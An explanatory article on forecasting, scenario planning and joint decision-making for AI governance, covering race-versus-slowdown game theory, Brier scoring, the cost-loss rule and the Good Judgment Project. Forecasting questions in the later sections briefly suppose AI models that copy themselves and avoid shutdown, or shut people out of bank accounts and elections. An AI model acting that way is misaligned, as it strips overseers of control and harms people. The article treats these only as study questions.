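# Forecasting, scenario planning and joint decision-making for institutions facing fast change in AI

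## What these systems are meant to do

Institutions use forecasting, scenario planning and joint decision-making to prepare for future events and act on them together. A forecasting panel estimates how likely an event is. A scenario describes one way events might unfold, so planners can test a plan against it. A joint decision tool helps several parties agree on an action that each will carry out. Armed forces and oil companies have used such methods for decades. Governments, companies and international bodies now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), which changes faster than most of them can write rules or agree on treaties.

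### Two developers who would both slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or pause for a time if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. In July Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, told reporters that pacing AI development was in everyone's interest. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had by then signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. They wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

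Two rivals had each signalled that they might slow down if others did too, but neither could count on the other. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* reports that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, argued that Anthropic did not want a pause and was promoting one ahead of an expected share sale. Any competitor had to consider that he might be right.

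Anthropic later slowed somewhat on its own, delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that this is a lot in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". On 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

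Three obstacles can keep two such developers from slowing down together. First, if neither can tell whether the next model will be able to break into banks or just write better code, neither knows how cautious to be. Second, neither may know what the other will do, and a developer that would gladly slow down if its rival did may race because it expects to be left behind. Third, a developer may gain by defecting. Even if it is sure that its rival will slow down, it may do better by racing because the rival has slowed.

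Ministries in two different countries might each accept a costly licensing rule for powerful models if the other adopted it too. But AI companies can relocate, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives this as a reason why national rules may lead regulators to compete with one another.

### The example in numbers

Each developer chooses once between slowing and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice.

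| A developer's payoff | when the other slows | when the other races |
|---|---|---|
| if it slows | 4 | 0 |
| if it races | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance, in the developer's judgement, that the other will slow, then the expected value of slowing is 4*p* and the expected value of racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* is above two thirds. A developer that puts the other's chance of slowing at 50% expects 2 from slowing and 2.5 from racing, so it races. At 80% the figures are 3.2 and 2.8, so it slows. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or a coordination game, in which both players want the same outcome but can miss it for lack of trust.

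If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the expected payoff from racing is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. That exceeds the 4*p* expected from slowing for every value of *p* from 0 to 1. Even a developer certain that the other will slow does better by racing, with a payoff of 5 instead of 4. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American policy research organisation (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*).

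A forecast of the rival's behaviour helps a developer in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. If a developer initially thinks its rival is equally likely to slow or race, a perfect forecast lets it match the rival's choice in the stag hunt, which raises its average payoff from 2.5 to 3. In the prisoner's dilemma it races whatever the forecast, so its average payoff stays at 3.5.

Forecasts can also change the payoffs by revealing a danger. Suppose both developers in the prisoner's dilemma come to believe that racing, by either of them, carries a 40% chance of an accident that leaves both with nothing. Racing alone is now worth 60% of 5, or 3, which is less than the 4 each gets if both slow. Racing together is worth 60% of 2, or 1.2. The game has become a stag hunt, in which each developer does best to slow if the other slows, and a developer needs to be only about 55% confident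 that the other will slow for slowing to be the better choice. This change requires a forecast risk above 20%. At 10%, racing alone would still be worth 4.5, and the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers also have to believe the forecast. If only one accepts the 40% figure, the other keeps racing, and the one that sees the danger still does better by racing, which is worth 1.2, than by slowing, which is worth 0.

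A shared forecast can change what each side expects of the other, or reveal a danger that makes racing less attractive. If a gain from defecting remains once everyone has the facts, no forecast will remove it, but other measures can. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* examines why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. Its most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure make those companies bear more of the cost of their own failures. Measures like these reduce the gain from defecting.

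### Which game is it?

Researchers dispute which of these games AI developers and governments are playing, mostly because they disagree about the size of the danger. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose an ordinary or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for people on most or all economic and military tasks. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*. A country that keeps to the ordinary path while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating alone therefore brings an extra expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain exceeds *c*, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less than *c*, they face a coordination game. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is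 0.25, the gain is 2, and any shared loss above 2 makes mutual restraint stable. The model assumes that both countries already agree on *c*. In practice that agreement is the hard part, and a trusted forecast would have to help them reach it.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the same comparison to calculate how likely disaster must be before the race becomes a stag hunt. The chance must exceed 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. One reader objected that a leader who hopes advanced AI will spare them death from ageing may value winning very highly. The objection has force because the payoffs that matter are the decision-makers' own, which a forecast of the danger does not measure.

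The danger may also grow so gradually that nobody notices it when choosing. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe play earns more than safe play in every round, whatever the other player does. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding a final loss. Once the risk of that loss passes about 13%, the safe pair can expect more points, even though the advantage of unsafe play in each round is unchanged.

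In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety. A pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium if neither firm gains by departing from it alone. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. When the risk is high, the reverse is true. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, so forecasts of a rival's behaviour matter most there. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

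### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, companies, jobs and laws have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

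Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones. By September 2026, Amodei thought the models were well worth studying and wanted development to slow down. Slowing had meanwhile become more costly, as roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to hopes for AI, according to Axios.

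When AI changes fast, institutions have less time between when it is too early to act and when it is too late. Anthropic reported that the length of software tasks that models can complete had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. In March 2024, models could complete tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later the figure was an hour and a half, and a year after that it was twelve hours. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law, task length grows about elevenfold between the first draft and the vote when it doubles every seven months, and 64-fold when it doubles every four. At the faster rate, hardly anyone still uses the systems that the drafters heard evidence about by the time the legislature votes.

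Speed also makes it harder to trust a rival. Anthropic pointed out that the inspection regimes behind arms treaties took decades to build, and that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Abraham and colleagues explain that patient rivals who deal with each other repeatedly, with no known last round, can deter each other from cheating by threatening to retaliate. The arrival of AGI would end these dealings and the chance to retaliate, so rivals can't rely on that threat. They can partly address the problem by agreeing on terms before the evidence comes in. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

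### Three families of tools

Forecasting estimates what is likely to happen. Its tools include expert panels, prediction polls (in which people state probabilities and a formula combines them), prediction markets and, more recently, AI systems that produce probabilities themselves. Forecasters can also help an institution anticipate what others will do, for example by estimating whether a rival will delay its next model.

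Scenario planning deals with the same uncertainty, but suits cases where nobody can list the possibilities well enough to give each a probability. Planners write out several possible courses of events and check whether a plan would work in each. In a tabletop exercise, people play the governments or companies involved and make decisions in turn, and they may learn how another party could react. A player's decisions in an afternoon's exercise are weak evidence of what a real minister would do.

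Joint decision tools address uncertainty about others most directly. They include facilitated talks, pledges that bind only if enough others sign, and outside inspection. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes early designs for AI-based versions, including automated negotiation over confidential information and monitoring systems that check compliance without exposing secrets. Inspection shows each party whether the other has kept its word, but it makes racing alone less rewarding only if being caught leads to some penalty or loss. Amodei's plan also separates inspection from limits on the pace of progress. Anthropic committed on its own to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, but common limits require other companies to join and, in part, government support.

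The three families have separate origins. At RAND after the Second World War, Olaf Helmer and colleagues developed the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates and revise them after seeing the group's. Herman Kahn, also at RAND, wrote scenarios of nuclear war. Royal Dutch Shell brought scenarios into corporate planning around 1970 and had considered a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 oil crisis. The University of Iowa opened a small market where people bet real money on the 1988 US presidential election. US intelligence agencies paid for large forecasting tournaments in the 2010s, and in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute began putting questions about AI to panels of experts and proven forecasters.

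### Stating a forecast and scoring it

Officials and experts often prefer to express probabilities in words rather than numbers. At a conference hosted by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. In the stag hunt above, a developer should race at 20% and slow down at 80%, so two colleagues could draw opposite conclusions from the same memo.

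A probability expresses how likely an event is as a number between 0 and 1, or 0% and 100%. A sensible starting point is the base rate, the frequency with which similar events have happened before. If 10 of the last 20 technology bills in a parliament passed by the date their sponsors had named, the base rate is 50%, and a forecaster adjusts that figure up or down based on the details of the new bill.

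The question also needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding the answer after the date has passed. For example, "Will the company announce on its website by 31 March that it has postponed training its next model by at least 30 days?" comes much closer to meeting this requirement than "Will the company slow down?", which has no criteria.

Tetlock names calibration and resolution as two properties of good forecasting. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not, and is unrelated to resolution criteria. It matters because a person who gave the base rate every time could be well calibrated without telling anybody anything new.

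The Brier score reflects both. It is the average, across all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. In this example, two invented analysts forecast whether each of four bills will pass on time.

| Bill | Outcome | Analyst A | Squared error | Analyst B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
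| 1 | passed (1) | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 |
| 2 | failed (0) | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0.00 |
| 3 | failed (0) | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0.00 |
| 4 | passed (1) | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.075** | | **0.2025** |

Analyst B got three bills exactly right but still has a much worse score because of one confident miss. Answering 50% on every question would score 0.25, barely worse than B. Four questions are far too few to rank anyone.

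Squaring the error also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes 70% and writes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 on that question. Writing 90% to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.25, and writing 100% raises it to 0.30.

Analysts can score a prediction market in the same way, because its price works as a probability. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a 2021 review by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if a Democrat wins an election. A price of $0.54 implies a chance of about 54%, provided that traders price the contract sensibly. Yagudin and colleagues wrote the review for a lending company considering setting up such markets, and advised against it in most cases. Many large firms had tried internal markets, often with accurate results, but most had let them lapse. Yagudin and colleagues reasoned that a market that changes no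 decisions will normally have a negligible effect, however accurate its probabilities are.

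## Choosing questions that a decision depends on

An institution can start with a decision it has to make and work back to the questions that the decision depends on. This helps it avoid paying for forecasts that change nothing.

### From a decision to a question

Suppose a health ministry fears that criminals will use AI to break into its hospitals' computers. Its officials should first list their options, which are to pay 10 million to protect the hospitals for the coming year or to leave the systems as they are. Then they should ask what would make them switch from one to the other. The choice depends on how likely a damaging attack is, how much it would cost (say 100 million) and how much of that loss protection would prevent (say all of it). The officials are fairly sure of the amounts but not of the probability, so they should ask forecasters to estimate it. They could not choose between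 the options just by knowing how quickly AI models are getting better at hacking.

The question also needs resolution criteria. People could argue about what counts as "serious" or "AI" in "Will hospitals suffer a serious AI attack?" A clerk could settle this version: "Between 1 January and 31 December, will the ministry's incident register record an intrusion that makes hospitals cancel at least 5,000 appointments?" It leaves out AI because investigators may never learn what tools the attackers used, and the protection works whether or not they used AI.

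*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a template for this step. The question writer drafts several versions and compares how much of the original worry each one captures, how easily it could be settled and how much effort it demands of forecasters. The writer also imagines cases in which the question would give a misleading answer. For example, a theft of a million patient records that disrupted no appointments would not count in the hospital question, though the ministry would care about it. McCaslin and colleagues also adjusted thresholds to avoid questions whose answers were nearly certain in advance, since people learn little from them.

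### How likely is likely enough?

Protection costs 10 million whether or not an attack comes. Going without costs 100 million if an attack comes and nothing otherwise, so its average cost is 100 million times the probability of an attack. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when that probability exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it avoids. This is the cost-loss rule, which meteorologists have used for decades to judge forecasts. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson use the same ratio as the hospital example and say that a user whose precautions cost a tenth of the loss should take them whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%.

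In this rule, the loss means only the part that the action would prevent. If protection would save 60 million of the 100 million, the ministry should act once the probability reaches about 17%.

The rule minimises the average loss, but an institution may worry more about a ruinous run of bad luck. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, models a month of daily warnings about an event with a 1-in-30 chance each day, where precautions again cost a tenth of the loss. The average monthly loss was lowest when the system raised false alarms on about 8% of the days without an event, but losses in unusually bad months were lowest at about 23%. Under Stephenson's assumptions, accepting the higher false-alarm rate raises the share of events caught from about 48% to 75%. An institution that can absorb frequent small costs but could not survive a disaster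 therefore has reason to act at a probability somewhat below the cost-loss threshold.

### What a forecast is worth

Say the ministry's own estimate of the chance of an attack is 8%. Because this is below 10%, the ministry does not buy protection, and its expected cost is 8 million. It could consult a panel before deciding. Officials think there is a 20% chance that the panel would estimate 25% and an 80% chance that it would estimate 3.75%. Weighted by their chances, these estimates average 8%, as they should if the officials trust both the panel and their own estimate.

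If the panel answers 25%, the ministry buys protection for 10 million. If the panel answers 3.75%, the ministry doesn't buy it and faces an expected cost of 3.75 million. The overall expected cost is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3.75, or 5 million, down from 8 million without the panel. The difference of 3 million is the value of the information, and the most the ministry should pay for it. A perfect forecast would be worth 7.2 million, because the ministry would then buy protection only in the 8% of cases where an attack was coming.

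The same panel can be worth much less to an institution with different costs. The table changes only the price of protection.

| Price of protection (millions) | Expected cost without the panel | Expected cost with the panel | Value of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 30 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

If protection costs 2 million, the ministry buys it even when the panel answers 3.75%, and if it costs 30 million, the ministry doesn't buy it even when the panel answers 25%. The panel is equally accurate in every row, but it is worth most where the ministry was close to undecided.

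These figures assume that the panel is calibrated. If attacks instead followed 9% of its 25% forecasts and 7.75% of its 3.75% forecasts, a ministry that trusted the panel would pay 8.2 million on average, slightly more than if it had never asked.

An institution with records of past warnings can check them directly. Stephenson compares the hit rate (the share of events that a warning preceded) with the false alarm rate (the share of non-events that a warning preceded). For a user who would otherwise do nothing, warnings save money on average only if the first divided by the second exceeds

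[*r* / (1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *s*) / *s*],

where *r* is the cost divided by the loss and *s* is how often the event happens. For the ministry this comes to about 1.3. Its panel would warn before 62.5% of attacks and in about 16% of quiet years, a ratio of 3.8, so it passes easily. For an event with a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the same costs, the ratio would have to exceed 111. Few warning systems for rare disasters are likely to be that discriminating, unless precautions are very cheap compared with the loss.

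### Precise questions and useful ones

Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, is often asked to help organisations set up their own tournaments. Story nearly always advises against it, for reasons set out in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*. Participants want a fair contest, which needs simple questions whose answers nobody can dispute afterwards, such as whether North Korea will test-launch an intercontinental missile that flies more than 900 miles before 31 October 2024. The people paying for the tournament want to know how worried they should be about North Korea, or what to do about it. Story thinks the two kinds of question overlap only a little, and that organisers give up much of the tournament's usefulness to keep people taking part.

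Part of the gap comes from not having named a decision. "How worried should we be?" is vague because it isn't tied to anything the reader might do. A navy that must decide by autumn whether to station a radar ship in the Pacific might find the missile question very useful. But naming a decision doesn't close the whole gap, since the hospital question also does not cover the theft of patient records.

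Story's other objection is harder to answer. People can write questions only about risks they have already thought of, so a list of narrow questions will miss the rest. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Story found skilled forecasters' views on masks, airborne transmission and the arrival of vaccines well worth hearing, but the forecasters shared them mostly on Twitter, in group chats and in private briefings, and seldom through the official forecasting platforms. This is one insider's recollection, and Story was promoting an alternative service, the Swift Centre, but the objection about unasked questions does not depend on it.

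To address this, the Swift Centre gives a panel of well-calibrated forecasters one large topic, such as whether Russia will use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The forecasters choose the sub-questions, add written comments and help produce a full briefing. For the hospitals, a panel might forecast the release of a freely downloadable model that can break into a well-defended test network, the number of hospitals still running unsupported software in June, and the chance that an attack on one hospital spreads to others. Together, the answers would cover much more of the problem than a count of cancelled appointments, though no single answer would settle how worried to be.

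An institution can also ask forecasters to warn of events that its existing questions don't cover. Every month, for example, each forecaster could name one such event that might change the ministry's choice and give it a rough probability. Officials would turn the serious ones into forecasting questions. They should read every reply, because a danger that only one person has noticed won't be among the most common answers.

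Story estimates that an internal tournament costs six figures or more, much of it for the skilled work of writing and checking questions. The ministry could easily justify that expense because it stands to save 3 million, but an organisation with no decision to make would be wasting its money.

### Asking what happens if

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another event happens or a decision is made. The ministry might ask for the chance of an attack if somebody releases the downloadable hacking model by June, and the chance if nobody does. Suppose the answers are 25% and 3.75%, and the chance of a release is 20%. These are the same figures as the panel's, so waiting to see whether the model is released is again worth 3 million, provided no attack comes before June and the ministry can still buy protection then at the same price.

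Conditional forecasts can easily contradict overall ones. A forecaster might give an attack a probability of 8%, a release 50%, and an attack after a release 30%. The last two figures imply a 15% chance of a release followed by an attack, which is more than the 8% given for any attack. McCaslin and colleagues programmed their survey to flag this error and prompt the forecaster to revise.

A more serious mistake is to assume that conditional forecasts show a decision's effect. Suppose a government is equally likely to face a dangerous generation of AI models or a mild one. A licensing rule would cut the chance of a major accident from 40% to 30% if the models are dangerous, and from 10% to 5% if they are mild. Because governments tend to regulate when they see danger, suppose it adopts the rule 80% of the time in the dangerous case and 20% in the mild one. An accurate forecaster would then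 give a 25% chance of an accident if the government adopts the rule and 16% if it doesn't. The rule looks harmful although it reduces the risk in both cases. Officials can avoid this mistake by asking for separate forecasts for dangerous and mild models. Traders in conditional contracts, which count only if a named decision goes ahead, face the same problem.

A single conditional forecast mixes the evidence an event provides with the event's effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, experts thought human extinction was more than twice as likely if AI first caused a serious but limited harm, known as a warning shot, than if it did not. One reader objected that a warning shot might frighten leaders into acting and so reduce the danger. Both can be right, because a warning shot is evidence that AI is dangerous and may also cause people to make it safer.

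### Finding the early signs that matter

Many decisions about AI depend on outcomes decades away, so forecasts of those outcomes can't be scored before the decisions must be made. McCaslin and colleagues looked for nearer events that would help people estimate whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate, for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then named events that would change it substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The team turned the answers into 75 questions and asked eight superforecasters to rate a selection.

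The ratings combined how likely an event was with how much it would change the forecaster's estimate of the risk of extinction. The score is the average share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove, so a question whose answer settled whether extinction would happen would score 100%. The institute calls this value of information too, but it measures only how much beliefs would change, whether or not anyone would act differently.

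Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two public forecasting platforms. One high-scoring interview question, about whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of such things as their bank accounts, elections or the internet, scored 3.55%, while the best platform question scored 0.28%. People on those platforms were not looking for signs of extinction, so the result mainly shows that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how informative it is. The scores are also fragile. With so few raters, one enthusiast could lift a question's average, and the experts' scores for 2030 put a question in second place that the team had picked at random from the bottom half of its first screening. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that most users conduct shorter interviews and write only one or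 two questions from each.

### Questions that divide people who disagree

When two camps inside an institution want different policies, a useful question is one whose answer would bring them closer. The camps need to expect different answers, even when the answer matters to both. If they agree on how likely each answer is, they can expect to stay just as far apart on average, unless their positions would cross.

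Suppose Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and Ben puts it at 1%. Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that models will show a particular dangerous ability by 2030. She would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 24% if they do and lower it to 4% if they don't. Ben gives the ability a 20% chance of appearing, and would move to 4% if it does and 0.25% if it doesn't. Their estimates, now 19 points apart, would be 20 points apart if the ability appears and less than 4 if it doesn't. Averaging their forecasts gives the ability a 50% chance of appearing, which makes the expected gap about 12 points.

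The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 AI experts who were concerned about the technology and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Participants forecast whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Each side had to explain the other's arguments, and both proposed questions that would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

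The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Outside events explain part of even this small convergence, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining disagreement.

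One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. Concerned participants would worry somewhat less if years of progress passed without one. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, and about many of its abilities, did worse.

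Concerned participants learned most from questions about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while sceptics learned most from questions about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Concerned participants gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years, and sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, which few events before 2030 could settle. The institute did not ask how several surprises at once would change participants' forecasts, though these might change them more than any single answer. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

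An institution may not need to resolve such a disagreement before it acts. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". By the cost-loss rule, people who put the risk at 0.12% and people who put it at 20% should both support any precaution that costs less than 0.12% of the loss it would avoid. The disagreement matters for more expensive precautions, such as a long halt to AI development, and a question that might resolve it is most useful for deciding on those.

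### A share of votes reported as a probability

Even a well-chosen question can fail because of its wording. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel of several hundred AI experts. One early question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at that date as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

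Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, pointed out that a share of votes differs from a probability. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The institute scores answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer is the average expected share, 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Another expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. That expert should answer 23%.

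The institute chose the odd wording so that researchers could score the forecasts. In 2030 people may still argue about which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. The institute's staff also thought the panel's collective judgement more trustworthy than one person's. They accepted the criticism of how they had reported the result, however, and by early December 2025 had corrected both the report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

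They had already agreed to a separate correction. Panelists had to pick the best match among three scenarios, so a vote for "rapid" need not mean that everything in that description had happened. Even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it had AI doing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. An expert who expected less had no lower option to choose.

Changing the report's wording could not fix the answers. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others gave their own probability of rapid progress instead of the share of votes the institute had asked for. This was one of 18 questions, and the institute's researchers said their main findings did not depend on it, but many readers would have looked for this number in particular.

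One critic suggested splitting the question in two. Panelists would first state their own probability for each scenario, which nobody would score. They would then forecast how the panel will vote, which researchers can score in 2030. Asking a few respondents to explain in their own words what they think each question means could catch this kind of mistake before several hundred experts answer.

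## Collecting and combining people's forecasts

Once an institution has written its questions, it has to decide whom to ask, whether those people may see each other's answers, and how to combine their answers. A meeting is quick, but participants can easily adopt the most senior person's opinion. More careful methods let people learn from each other with less pressure to defer.

### The Delphi method

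Suppose a health ministry wants 15 security specialists to estimate the chance of a damaging attack on its hospitals. In the Delphi method, a facilitator sends them the question, and each replies privately with a probability and reasons. The facilitator then sends everyone the median, the spread of answers and the arguments, with names removed. The specialists can revise their answers, and the facilitator asks anyone still far from the median to explain why. After two or three rounds, or once the answers stop changing, the ministry receives the final median, the remaining spread and the main arguments on each side.

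Anonymity lets a junior specialist contradict a famous one, and lets the famous one change position without embarrassment. But the answers can converge without becoming more accurate, because some people will move towards the median just to avoid writing another explanation. The facilitator should therefore also report the first-round answers.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's regular surveys of AI experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. At that rate, three Delphi rounds would take 15 specialists about 33 hours in total. The facilitator would probably need several weeks, mostly for chasing replies and summarising arguments. Delphi is a good choice when few people know the subject, their reasons matter as much as their numbers, and no outcome will be known soon enough to score their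 forecasts.

### Prediction polls and tournaments

In a prediction poll, forecasters enter probabilities on a website and change them whenever they learn something new, rather than in fixed rounds. A formula combines the current answers. This suits an institution that needs an up-to-date figure for a decision it reviews often. Collecting one set of answers from a panel of 339 experts, at 44 minutes each, takes about 250 hours of their time. Staff also have to write the questions, remind people to update and rule on the outcomes.

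A forecasting tournament scores and ranks its participants. The organisers compute each person's Brier score for every day a question is open and average the results, which rewards people for being right early. They also need a rule for missing answers, or forecasters could climb the ranking by answering only easy questions. The largest tournament team gave anyone who skipped a question the average score of the others in their group.

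Tournaments take the most resources because they need many questions that resolve soon and enough time to distinguish skill from luck. They make sense for an institution that expects to ask such questions for years and wants to know whose forecasts to trust.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2010 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, funded a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities on questions the agencies had chosen, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won so clearly that IARPA stopped funding the other teams after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. But Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found in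 *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that the agencies made almost no use of the method in their own reports.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two seasons, which covered 199 questions. The project recruited through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Volunteers had to have a university degree and take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The first season began with 2,246 people, including those who traded in prediction markets. Most were American men, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training, so the results come from an unusually educated group.

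The project paid active participants $150 in the first season and $250 in the second, regardless of their accuracy. If all 1,648 people who started the second season had qualified, that season's payments alone would have come to about $412,000.

In the first season, the project randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of training or to no training. The more effective kind took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The project also randomly assigned people to forecast alone, to forecast alone but see the distribution of other people's answers, to join online teams of up to 25, or to trade in a market.

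People who saw the distribution were more accurate than people who saw nothing, which partly supports the use of feedback in a Delphi study. Teams whose members could also exchange articles and criticise each other's reasoning were more accurate still. The comparison with Delphi is loose, because the people who saw the distribution were given no arguments with it and did not work in fixed rounds.

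Before the second season, the project put the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people, in five teams of 12. These were the first superforecasters. The table gives second-season Brier scores for questions open at least a month, grouped by when people made their forecasts. The project's own scores run from 0 to 2 because it adds the errors on both answers to a yes-or-no question. The table halves them, so answering 50% every time would score 0.25 on yes-or-no questions.

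| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| In a team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone did little better than if they had answered 50% to every question. In the middle weeks, training cut their error by 8%, teamwork by 18% and the two together by 28%. Training did not improve teams' forecasts in the first or last week. However, some forecasters counted as untrained had received the weaker training a year earlier, so these comparisons would understate its effect.

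The superforecasters' error in the middle weeks was about a third lower than that of trained teams. They did not slip back towards the average, as they would have if their earlier success had been luck. But the project also gave them a flattering title and able teammates, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. The project kept no comparison group of equally good forecasters in ordinary teams, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from picking the right people.

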